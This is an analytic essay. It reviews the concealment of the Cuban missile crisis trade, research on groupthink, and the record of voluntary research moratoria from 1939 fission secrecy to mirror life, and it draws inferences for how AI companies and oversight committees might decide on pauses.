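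The concealment began as soon as the crisis ended. When Khrushchev put the terms in a letter, Robert Kennedy returned it to Dobrynin. The president then gave a long off-the-record interview to a friend, the journalist Charles Bartlett. Bartlett and Stewart Alsop used it for an article in the *Saturday Evening Post* that portrayed the president as a man who "never lost his nerve" and Adlai Stevenson as the one who wanted to trade away the missiles. According to Dobbs, the two men differed mainly in that Stevenson would have offered the trade at the beginning, while Kennedy kept it for the end.

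Officials concluded that firmness and careful signals had beaten the Soviet Union. Dobbs cites the historian Eliot Cohen, who connects this belief to Vietnam. President Johnson personally chose bombing targets in the North to send messages to its leaders, much as Kennedy had used the blockade to send one to Khrushchev. The North Vietnamese responded by escalating too. Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara as defence secretary, also thought the missile crisis had deeply influenced the architects of the war. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have negotiated more seriously if he had known that Kennedy made a concession. Bundy later wrote that keeping the concession secret had misled colleagues and successors into believing that standing firm had been enough.

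This may be true of Johnson, but it can't explain the rest of his government. McNamara, Rusk and Bundy were in the small meeting where Kennedy decided to offer the Jupiters, and all three went on to support escalation in Vietnam. They knew about the concession and were still overconfident. The legend also persisted more than a decade after the trade became public. In an October 2002 speech making the case for war with Iraq, President George W. Bush praised Kennedy's willingness to use force but left out that Kennedy had resisted his advisers' calls for a military strike.

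The motive for a retelling is not always as clear as the Kennedys' was. Torigian (2021) notes in *Article Review 1024* that many famous Cold War anecdotes are inaccurate, including the one about Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations, which probably never happened. Other stories, such as those of Compton's odds and the pause before Asilomar, simply changed as people retold them. The Conversation's article on 1983 wrongly says that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors.

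### Checking a near-miss story

Before drawing a lesson from a near miss, a reader can ask four things:

1. Who first told the story, and how long after the event?
2. Did the person who gets the credit have the power to cause or prevent the disaster?
3. If that person had acted differently, which safeguard came next, and would it probably have worked?
4. Who gains from this version?

The story about Perroots is a good test case. It rests largely on a letter he wrote in January 1989, more than five years after Able Archer, which first became public in 2021. He could only advise Minter, who decided the alert level. If Minter had raised the alert, the Soviets might have escalated too. But if Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, Soviet leaders would still have waited for nuclear explosions on their own soil before retaliating.

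Perroots wrote the letter to complain that American intelligence had not taken the Soviet alarm seriously enough, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But he claimed little credit for himself in it. He had told Minter that there was too little evidence to justify a higher alert, and he admitted he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known in 1983 what he found out later.

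## Whether small groups under pressure deliberate or conform

People who credit ExComm with the peaceful end of the missile crisis assume that a small group can think better than its members would alone. Psychologists have debated this for more than fifty years, largely by testing Janis's theory of groupthink. The theory is far more popular than the evidence warrants, but parts of it have held up.

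### What Janis proposed

Janis's *Groupthink* begins with a question Kennedy asked after the Bay of Pigs, where Castro's army defeated a brigade of Cuban exiles backed by the CIA: "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis thought that even intelligent members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically. On his account, the main reason is not fear of punishment but that members have absorbed the group's norms, so they sincerely come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority favours.

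In the theory of groupthink, closeness leads a group into groupthink only when other conditions are present. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), an article highly critical of the theory, describes these conditions. Some are faults in how the group works: it is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a view, it has no methodical procedure, or its members are too alike. Others come from the situation, such as an outside threat with little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's, or a recent failure that has shaken the members' confidence.

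Janis expected such a group to show eight symptoms. Its members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and think their enemies too evil, weak or stupid to deal with. They press doubters to conform, keep their own doubts to themselves and mistake silence for agreement, while self-appointed "mindguards" keep unwelcome information from the leader.

The group then decides badly. It considers only a few options, often two, and doesn't re-examine its first choice when new risks appear or look for merits in the options it rejected. It rarely asks experts, pays attention mainly to facts that suit it, and makes no plan for failure. ExComm seems to have made this last mistake when it neglected to plan for the blockade failing.

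### Why Janis paired the Bay of Pigs with the missile crisis

Janis found the symptoms throughout the Bay of Pigs meetings. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, objected strongly in a memorandum but by his own account raised only "a few timid questions" in the room. Robert Kennedy told him at a party not to press his objections further. Rusk failed to pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. The president asked more sceptical questions than anyone, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately. He also did not call on Schlesinger when he went round the table for votes.

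Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and Robert Kennedy all sat in ExComm eighteen months later. If much the same people failed once and then succeeded, their intelligence can't explain the difference, so Janis looked at what Kennedy had changed about the way they worked. From this case and the planning of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, he drew nine recommendations:

1. The leader asks every member to act as a critic and accepts criticism of his own ideas.
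2. Leaders state no preference at the start.
3. Several outside groups, under different leaders, work on the same question.
4. Members consult trusted colleagues in their own departments and report back.
5. Outside experts attend and challenge the core members.
6. At least one member argues against the majority.
7. The group spends a long session on a rival's warning signals and writes alternative accounts of its intentions.
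8. The group sometimes splits in two and then compares conclusions.
9. After a provisional agreement, a "second-chance" meeting hears any remaining doubts.

Janis admitted that these have costs. Open debate takes time that a crisis may not allow, and outside groups make leaks more likely.

The pairing is weaker evidence than it looks. By 1962 Kennedy had learned to distrust military assurances, so he might have done better even with the old procedures. The tasks also differed. In 1961 the advisers were judging a plan the CIA had already made, while in 1962 they had to draw up their own. And Janis knew how each case had ended before he looked for symptoms, so hindsight may have biased what he found.

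### Tests on historical decisions

The most thorough check is *Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992). According to Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Tetlock and colleagues took ten decisions, seven that Janis had analysed and three he had suggested as candidates. They described each group from historians' accounts with a Q-sort, in which a reader ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each one fits, and compared the results with ideal profiles of groupthink and of vigilant decision-making.

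All seven of Janis's cases matched his classifications. But President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not fit the groupthink profile, so a group can evidently decide with some care and still fail.

Tetlock and colleagues also tested the chain of causes. Faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to agreement-seeking, which was linked to the symptoms of groupthink, and those symptoms to poor decision-making. Cohesion and stressful situations were only weakly linked to agreement-seeking. However, the study relied on accounts by historians who knew how each decision had turned out and may therefore have described the failed groups as more conformist.

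In 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley reexamined the same seven cases and found groupthink even in the missile crisis, Janis's model of success. He applied the term to ExComm's quick agreement that it needed a tough military response, but not to its careful consideration of which one. This fits the tapes, in which the advisers spent little time on whether to act at all.

### Friends, strangers and directive leaders

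Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies. In one, Matie Flowers had groups play school administrators who had to decide what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Some groups were friends and others were strangers, and she trained their leaders either to direct the discussion or to hold back. Each member had some information the others lacked, so she could count how much of it they shared. Groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

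Carrie Leana asked groups to rank six employees for layoff. When a directive leader stated a solution early, the group tended to adopt it, although its members privately agreed with the group's choice less than members of other groups did. They were going along with the leader, whereas Janis described sincere conversion. Close-knit groups also censored themselves less than the others, the opposite of what Janis expected.

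The two kinds of evidence agree on some of Janis's conditions and not on others:

| Condition | Historical cases | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Close-knit group | Poor predictor of groupthink | Little or no support; in three studies close groups censored themselves less |
| Leader who pushes a view | Good predictor | Four studies support it, one is mixed |
| No methodical procedure | Good predictor when combined with other faults of structure | Three studies give some support, one none |
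| Insulation from outsiders | Good predictor | One study, with mixed results |
| Similar members | Studies disagree | Too little evidence |
| Stress and time pressure | Poor predictor | Mixed results |

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, judged groupthink theory more harshly on the basis of much the same studies. Researchers had published fewer than two dozen empirical tests in 25 years, and few of the experiments produced the bad decisions the theory is supposed to explain. Directive leaders narrowed the discussion but usually did not make the outcome measurably worse. Researchers also disagreed about whether groupthink requires all of Janis's conditions or only some, which makes the theory hard to refute.

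Aldag also cites an experiment from 2000 in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions on people playing roles. The results supported two predictions, and for seven others they were significant in the opposite direction.

Janis's defenders can answer that he was writing about decisions under extreme stress, and that ranking imaginary employees doesn't put people under the stress ExComm felt. That objection is fair, but it also weakens the experiments that support his claims about leadership. Those claims are better supported than the rest of his theory because the evidence from presidents' advisers agrees with the evidence from experimental groups.

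### Better procedure and better outcomes

Careful decision-making seems to go with better outcomes. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, scored presidential decisions in 19 crises since the Second World War for seven defects, such as a poor search for information, and had outside experts rate the results. Crises with more defects tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that their sources on the missile crisis were incomplete in light of new evidence. The missile crisis was their best-documented case, so the evidence on the other 18 may be even less reliable.

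Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, returned to those crises to look for the causes of the defects. Five conditions were associated with faulty decisions: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, overestimating the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure to agree. The last three are close to being symptoms of groupthink, so the first two are better evidence of its causes. Whether the group had recently failed and how similar its members were made no difference.

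*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) examines 31 newer decisions, made from 1975 to 1993, with outcomes rated by 21 experts. Stress and short deadlines mattered very little, while the group's structure and its handling of information were significantly related to results. Schafer and Crichlow's later book covers 39 cases. *Group Thinking* (Fulton, 2010), a review of that book, notes that they tested 37 variables, nearly as many as the cases, so chance could easily account for some of the correlations.

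The book also recommends a confident leader with a high need for power. But in one of the experiments Esser reviewed, groups with such leaders shared less information and considered fewer options. Perhaps forceful leaders are good at getting decisions carried out but hear less from their groups before deciding.

An easy crisis might also produce both calmer meetings and a better ending. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) partly addresses this objection. It uses every American case in a large dataset of international crises and finds that the advisory structure and the leader's traits shaped how severe the violence was, even after controlling for differences in power and the setting of the conflict. That is evidence that procedure matters, though less violence does not always mean success.

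Good procedure may not remove biases that all members of a group share. The political scientist Carly Wayne ran group experiments with three colleagues and concludes that groups "may be just as likely as individuals" to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, Harvard Gazette, 2022).

### Whether ExComm conformed too

The historian Lubna Qureshi (2026) thinks Janis was wrong about his best example, ExComm. In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a paper for that year's American Historical Association meeting, she argues that the group worked from false premises throughout. In her account, its members assumed that Khrushchev's missiles were part of a plan against West Berlin, when he was responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. She adds that the White House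 smeared Stevenson as an appeaser because he wanted a peaceful settlement without a blockade.

She is largely right about Berlin, as later research on Khrushchev's motives suggests. But people can share a false belief because they have the same poor information. To show groupthink, she would need evidence that somebody doubted the Berlin theory and kept quiet, or that the others discouraged him from saying so. The treatment of Stevenson is better evidence of pressure, but the best-known attack on him appeared in the *Saturday Evening Post* after the crisis, so it could have deterred later dissenters but can't have silenced him in October.

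Her objection does show how little ExComm followed Janis's seventh recommendation, since its members never systematically compared explanations of Khrushchev's move.

### AI companies and crisis committees

None of these researchers studied an AI company, so what follows is inference. The nearest comparison is Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), who used a Q-sort to study the top managers of seven Fortune 500 companies, each at a time of success and a time of failure. Researchers could do the same for frontier AI developers.

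NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, may be a closer match to the release of an AI model. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements from the official investigation. Twice as many were evidence for groupthink as against it, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before launch. But the investigation followed a known disaster, and no comparable one exists for launches that went well.

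The most worrying feature is a founder whose preference everyone knows, because the evidence on leadership is the strongest. Janis would have the founder say nothing at the start, but this achieves little if the staff have heard the founder's views for years. OpenBrain's chief executive in *AI 2027* only pretends to be neutral. If his colleagues behave like Leana's groups, some will vote for his compromise without believing in it. Written estimates, which also help against hindsight bias, would guard against such conformity if members made them before he spoke.

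Secrecy probably makes things worse by limiting who can object, though the evidence on insulation is thinner. It can also let factual mistakes through even if nobody conforms, as it probably did in 1962. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers after the vote, whereas Janis would have included a few of them in the discussion before it.

Cohesion has predicted groupthink poorly, and colleagues who trust one another may speak more freely. A shared mission is less dangerous than the belief that often accompanies it, that the group is more responsible than its rivals. If a company's leaders are sure of this, they can come to treat anything that keeps them ahead as good for safety. Schafer and Crichlow linked this kind of overestimation of the group to faulty decisions.

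Leaders who own shares in the company, or fear losing to DeepCent, could each think independently and still arrive at the same convenient answer. Including members with no stake in the company would help more than appointing a devil's advocate, which would not change what the leaders stand to lose. Holding people accountable for the decision might also help. Marceline Kroon and colleagues had groups play prison administrators dealing with a riot, and those who expected to be held accountable made less risky choices. But the researchers thought accountability would not work on a group carried away by the prospect of a great success, which may be the more common mood before a major release.

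Open disagreement among staff is a good sign, since self-censorship and false unanimity are two of Janis's symptoms of groupthink. But how often objections change decisions is a better measure than how many objections there are. President Johnson's advisers tolerated dissenters but did not heed them. Janis reports that Johnson would greet his aide Bill Moyers at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". A safety team could end up in the same position, free to object because everyone expects its objections and nobody acts on them. Outspoken staff may also side with the founder, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed its chief executive in 2023.

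A government crisis committee would have a wider mix of members, but a new one would lack the traditions of impartial leadership and methodical procedure that seem to matter more. It might also depend on the company for its information. In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, Jost (2023) finds that leaders are less likely to miscalculate when several agencies inform them and compete to correct one another. Government evaluators with their own access to the model could inform the committee and correct what the company tells it. The company may resist this for the same reason that Jost gives for national leaders in *Bureaucracies at War*, which is that the institutions that supply the best information also give other people the power to punish the person in charge.

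Deciding by majority is one point in the Oversight Committee's favour. In an experiment Esser describes, groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that used majority rule. A 6–4 vote leaves four people on record as unconvinced, and they could ask for the second-chance meeting that Janis recommended.

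## Whether voluntary research moratoria hold

If a committee votes to pause but a rival can carry on, the committee has solved only part of its problem. It may then want a moratorium, in which everyone who could do the work agrees to stop. A voluntary moratorium depends on whether they keep that promise.

Biologists probably kept to their pause before Asilomar. Scientists and campaigners have tried to arrange similar halts in several other fields, with mixed results. For contrast, the table also includes an American funding pause that was not voluntary.

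| Attempt | Who asked | What was to stop | How long | Whether anyone broke it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists in the United States | Publication of findings on neutrons from uranium | Until further notice; a few weeks in practice | The French team never agreed, and published | The French refusal |
| Fission results, 1940 | Gregory Breit, an American physicist | Publication of sensitive fission papers in the United States | From June 1940, with no fixed end | No known breach | Wartime government secrecy replaced it |
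| H5N1 bird flu, 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | Experiments that could make the virus spread more easily among mammals | 60 days planned, one year in practice | No known breach | The researchers declared it over |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | The US government | Federally funded work that could make certain viruses more dangerous | About three years | Disputed | A new federal review policy |
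| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | The organisers of an international summit | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Until the method was safe and society broadly agreed | He Jiankui, in 2018 | Never formally ended |
| Large AI training runs, 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No leading developer announced that it would join | It never began |
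| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Creation of bacteria made of mirror-image molecules | Indefinite | Nobody is known to be trying | Still in force in 2026 |

### Joliot's refusal

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had been looking for a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. The discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938 made one plausible. If a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons, they could split other nuclei, which would release more neutrons, and the result might be a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to keep this knowledge from Germany.

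In February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in Paris. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and said he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

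The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. When Szilard first proposed secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!", but he agreed to hold back their papers after Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Once the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

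On 31 March Szilard and another refugee, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a plan to Joliot's colleague Hans Halban. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

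Joliot's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because a news service had reported that the Washington group had already found the neutrons. The report was wrong, because the group had seen only a few neutrons that appear seconds after fission, which did not reveal the secret. Szilard explained this by cable, and Joliot answered that he still wanted to publish.

So the mistake was not Joliot's main reason, and his colleagues later recalled several others. He believed in open science, and a member of his team described its relations with Fermi as "a kind of collaboration by publication", in an interview reproduced in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*. The French needed to be first if they were to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented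 pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

Joliot's team published its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5) in *Nature* on 22 April, so nobody had to uncover a breach. The paper prompted scientists in Germany to write to the education ministry and the war office, and a British physicist to warn his own government. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, had already given up on secrecy. He did not know how many other laboratories had agreed to it.

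### The same plan a year later

By the spring of 1940 Europe was at war, and Pegram had changed his mind. He asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and relied instead on deuterium, which they never had enough of.

In June Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a scientific committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group would circulate the sensitive ones privately and publish them eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the group controlled all American publication on fission, without government help. Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's radiation laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed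 the idea six months earlier.

Breit's plan was much like Szilard's, so its design can't explain why it worked when Szilard's had failed. By then Germany was defeating France, and Breit needed only American editors to agree, whereas Szilard had needed Joliot's agreement.

But neither plan asked anyone to stop doing research. Physicists who withheld their papers in 1940 could continue their work, and many of them soon used it to build a bomb. Their secrecy shows that scientists will keep results from an enemy, but not that they would give up research while an enemy might be doing it.

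### The year without H5N1 experiments

Flu researchers did stop work. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. An American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to omit details from the groups' papers that could help someone make a weapon.

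In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on any work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, called such suspensions "almost unheard of" and found only one earlier American example, the pause on recombinant DNA.

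The researchers gave up little by pausing their H5N1 work. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (CIDRAP News) reports that their letter did not mention delaying the two papers. Both were published in full that spring and summer, after the board reversed its advice. *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) reports that Anthony Fauci, who directed the American institute that funds most such research, said the pause affected only a handful of groups. Other flu research continued as usual.

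In February a meeting at the World Health Organization extended the pause until funders and regulators had set safety conditions. The researchers ended it in January 2013, although the United States and Japan had not finished their rules. Scientists in countries without finished rules were to keep waiting (Breindl, *Post-Discussion, Scientists End Voluntary Avian Flu Moratorium*, 2013). Kawaoka therefore could not restart, while Fouchier prepared to resume his work that had no American funding (CIDRAP News, *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*, 2013).

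Nobody seems to have broken the pause, though the evidence comes largely from the researchers themselves. In May 2013 a team in Harbin, China, published a study of 127 hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus, some of which spread between guinea pigs. CIDRAP News' *Study* (2013) reports that the team said it had finished all the experiments before the pause began, and that the pause had kept it from going on to test ferrets. If so, the pause held back even a laboratory with a striking result and an obvious next experiment.

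The pause did less to settle whether the experiments were worth their risks. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called ending it "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. The researchers had described the pause partly as time to explain the benefits of their work. They kept their agreement to stop, but critics had good reason to say that they also decided when the debate was over.

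### What a government pause added

Less than two years later, in October 2014, the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new properties) after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned, notes that the pause also applied to relevant projects that already had federal money.

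Every federal agency had to follow the pause, so a scientist turned away by one could not apply to another. An agency head could grant a waiver only if the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government promised to end the pause once it had a new policy. It finished that policy in December 2017, after two symposia, a contractor's risk analysis and a report by the advisory board.

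Scientists who disagreed with this pause still had to observe it if they wanted federal money, which is probably why it lasted three times as long as the voluntary one. The pause also changed what scientists reported in their papers. For example, *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses* (Ping, 2015) states that the team finished all its experiments before the pause began.

However, the government had trouble defining which research the pause covered. Epstein says the ambiguity of "gain-of-function" complicated American policy for a decade, because the phrase can describe almost any new trait. Critics later argued that the pause should have stopped coronavirus research in Wuhan that the NIH was helping to fund, but the NIH denied that the pause applied to that work. The policy was also limited to federal funding, so it did not cover privately funded research.

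### Edited babies and a letter nobody followed

The 2015 summit on gene editing had less influence over the people who might ignore it. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed that it was acceptable. But they had no power to enforce this, and they didn't name anyone to decide when the conditions had been met.

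In November 2018 the public learned that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had produced twin girls from edited embryos. Reporters found documents from his project in a Chinese register of clinical trials, and he announced the births himself just before the next summit. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Most of the field had observed the limit, but a single laboratory was able to break it, and the public found out only after the girls were born.

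Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke at Asilomar, had expected gene editing to be harder. In an article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, he argued that a group of mostly scientists was too self-interested to settle gene editing's ethical questions.

The 2023 letter asking for a pause on AI did not produce one. The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark helped to found, published it about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) says the pause was meant to give laboratories and experts time to develop safety protocols. It also notes that the institute reversed the biologists' order, holding its own Asilomar conference on AI in 2017 and asking for a pause six years later.

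Most heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the letter. Elon Musk did, and he launched his own AI company that July. The letter showed that many people wanted a pause, but the companies that would have had to stop had not committed to one.

### Mirror life in 2026

Life on Earth uses proteins and sugars that each twist in one direction. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of these molecules, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise the bacteria. Nobody can make such an organism yet, and most experts think it is ten to thirty years away, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

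In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included former leaders in the field, some of whom had received a $3 million grant in 2019 to work towards mirror cells. After a meeting at Asilomar in 2025, nearly 100 people signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. In Think Global Health, some of the original 38 write that, as far as they know, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped.

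The halt has gained support since then. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that UNESCO has recommended a global moratorium and that large charities, including the Sloan Foundation, have refused to fund research leading to a mirror organism. But in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect that some scientists may try to create one anyway, and warn that there would be few reliable signs beforehand.

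The scientists have agreed not to make mirror organisms, which nobody can do yet, but they agree much less about the steps that would come first. Kate Adamala, who shared the 2019 grant, would stop before anyone makes a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, is already trying to build one, according to Smithsonian Magazine. He told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a mirror ribosome could help to produce medicines.

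### Which explanations fit

The explanation that best fits the record is that moratoria hold when researchers have little to give up. The flu researchers kept their papers and most of their other work, and mirror biologists have so far given up only a distant goal. Joliot would have risked the credit and funding he needed for his next project by withholding his results. In 2023, AI companies would have had to delay their main products to pause.

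Having only a few people able to do the work seems to help less. In March 1939 only the teams in Paris and New York were doing the crucial measurement, and they still failed to agree. Both believed many other laboratories were close behind, and that belief mattered more than the true number. Still, a halt is more fragile when more people can do the work. Gene editing was cheap and widespread by 2018, so the summit depended on restraint from a great many people.

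A precise boundary lets people see what they have promised. The flu researchers named a virus and the property they would not give it. "More powerful than GPT-4" is less definite than it sounds, because OpenAI had not said how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, and nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it. Precision is not enough, since the limit on edited pregnancies was clear and was still broken.

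In most of these cases, as before Asilomar, breaches were easy to detect because scientists wanted credit, but often only after the harm had been done. Kalra and colleagues point out that this would be too late with mirror life, because the first successful experiment might be impossible to contain.

Funders can help enforce a voluntary agreement by withholding money. Fouchier could restart before Kawaoka partly because some of his money came from outside the United States. According to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), public agencies in the United States, China and the European Union paid for much of the early research on mirror biology. Those governments could therefore make that research much harder to continue. But a funder may want the work to resume. Fauci was eager to restart some H5N1 research before the final American policy was ready.

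Researchers accept a pause more easily when they have agreed on how it will end. The flu pause had an end date and later a set of conditions for resuming, and Breit promised to publish the withheld papers. Szilard's plan would have lasted until physicists were certain that publishing would do no harm, and they might never have been certain.

Rivalry can help or hurt a moratorium, depending on what people are asked to give up. Fear of Germany helped Breit persuade physicists to keep their results secret, because secrecy hurt only the other side. The same fear would have made it harder to persuade American physicists to stop their experiments. Competition for credit or money hurt the 1939 plan, and it was probably a larger obstacle for the AI companies.

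Whether a moratorium holds also seems to depend on who proposes it. The scientists who proposed the pauses on recombinant DNA and H5N1 were ready to stop their own experiments, and several scientists who wrote the warning on mirror life had already stopped theirs. Szilard worked on fission but could not speak for Fermi, and the Future of Life Institute was not training large models itself. However, scientists are more likely to propose a pause that would do little harm to their own work, so this pattern may partly reflect how much each pause would have disrupted research.

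Seven attempts are too few to separate these explanations. The H5N1 pause had nearly everything in its favour, so it doesn't show which advantages were necessary. The two fission plans are a better comparison because they involved the same subject and many of the same people. But the state of the war and the number of people who had to agree both changed between the two plans, so their effects can't be separated.

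### Short and cheap

A sceptic could say that these successes prove very little, because the scientists who kept their word gave up only a few experiments for months, or a goal they could not have reached for at least a decade. Nobody has shown that competitors will voluntarily give up something valuable for years.

Defenders of voluntary moratoria can reply that the organisers asked only for a short halt. The flu researchers promised to stop for 60 days and stopped for a year, so it would be unfair to call their pause a failure for not lasting ten years.

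The reply is a good defence of the flu researchers, but it doesn't make their pause better evidence about long halts. Its relevance to AI depends on what an AI pause would be for. Six months might be enough to run a defined set of tests on a new model. If developers needed years to learn how to tell whether a model was misaligned, they would need a longer halt, and none of these voluntary halts lasted that long when researchers had as much to give up. The moratorium on mirror life may be the first real test of whether one can, if it is still in force when somebody can build a mirror cell.

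### A halt among frontier developers

A handful of frontier developers would be about as easy to gather in one room as the flu researchers were, but most of the other conditions would be less favorable to a moratorium. With each month of delay, the developers could lose revenue and a lead over their rivals, and their investors have little reason to want a pause. They also don't need to publish to benefit from their research. A company could train a model in private and use it for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4, so outsiders might never learn that it had broken its promise.

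The developers would do better to propose the halt themselves than to wait for an outside letter. They could define it by the amount of computation used in training, as California's law does, and set a date for resuming and a list of tests to finish by then. A fixed limit would weaken as training methods improved, but this matters less over six months than over several years.

They would also need something like the editors who made Breit's plan work. Every important American paper on fission had to pass through a few journals, so Breit did not have to trust each physicist. The nearest equivalents for AI are probably the companies that supply advanced chips and run large data centres, which could report unusually large training runs to an inspector all the developers accepted. Without such a check, each developer would have to take its rivals' word, which Joliot would not do even with friendly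 laboratories.

One refusal could still end the agreement, as it did in 1939. Developers could each promise to stop only once all the named companies have agreed, and announce publicly who has signed. This would have helped Pegram, who gave up on secrecy without knowing how close Szilard was to success. It would not help with a developer that expects to gain more by continuing alone. Governments would probably have to require the pause in that case, or if it were to last years, and the United States and China would both have to take part.

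## How closely AI decisions resemble the historical cases

Advising AI developers to copy Breit's plan assumes that they are enough like the physicists of 1940 for it to work. Officials constantly rely on such comparisons. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a course for officials at Harvard, studied how often these comparisons go wrong.

### How to test an analogy

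Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes the checks that Neustadt and May recommended. Three of them matter most here:

1. List what is known, what is unclear and what is only presumed.
2. List the likenesses and differences between the past case and the present one. May thought that people who could not name at least three of each needed to discuss the analogy further.
3. Ask what new evidence would change a presumption. Neustadt and May called this "Alexander's Question".

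The first check might have spared President Carter a damaging quarrel in 1979. According to The New York Review of Books, his officials learned that Soviet troops were in Cuba and assumed they had arrived recently, but the troops had almost certainly been there since 1962. By the time anyone realized this, opponents of Carter's arms treaty with the Soviet Union had used the affair against it for months.

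But someone who already knows what he wants to do can write a list of similarities and differences to justify it. In June 1965 President Johnson was deciding whether to send many more troops to Vietnam, where France had lost a war eleven years before. McGeorge Bundy, still the national security adviser, concluded in *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (Bundy, 1965) that the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous". France had been a colonial power, divided at home and worn down by seven years of fighting, whereas 62 per cent of Americans approved of how Johnson was handling Vietnam.

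The New York Review of Books points out that Bundy compared the Americans near the start of their war with the French at the end of theirs. Comparing them with the French in 1950 or 1951 would have been much less comforting. Bundy's figures also make the military difference look larger than it was. He counted 470,000 men on the French side, but only 54,000 of their regulars were native Frenchmen, and there were already almost 70,000 Americans in Vietnam.

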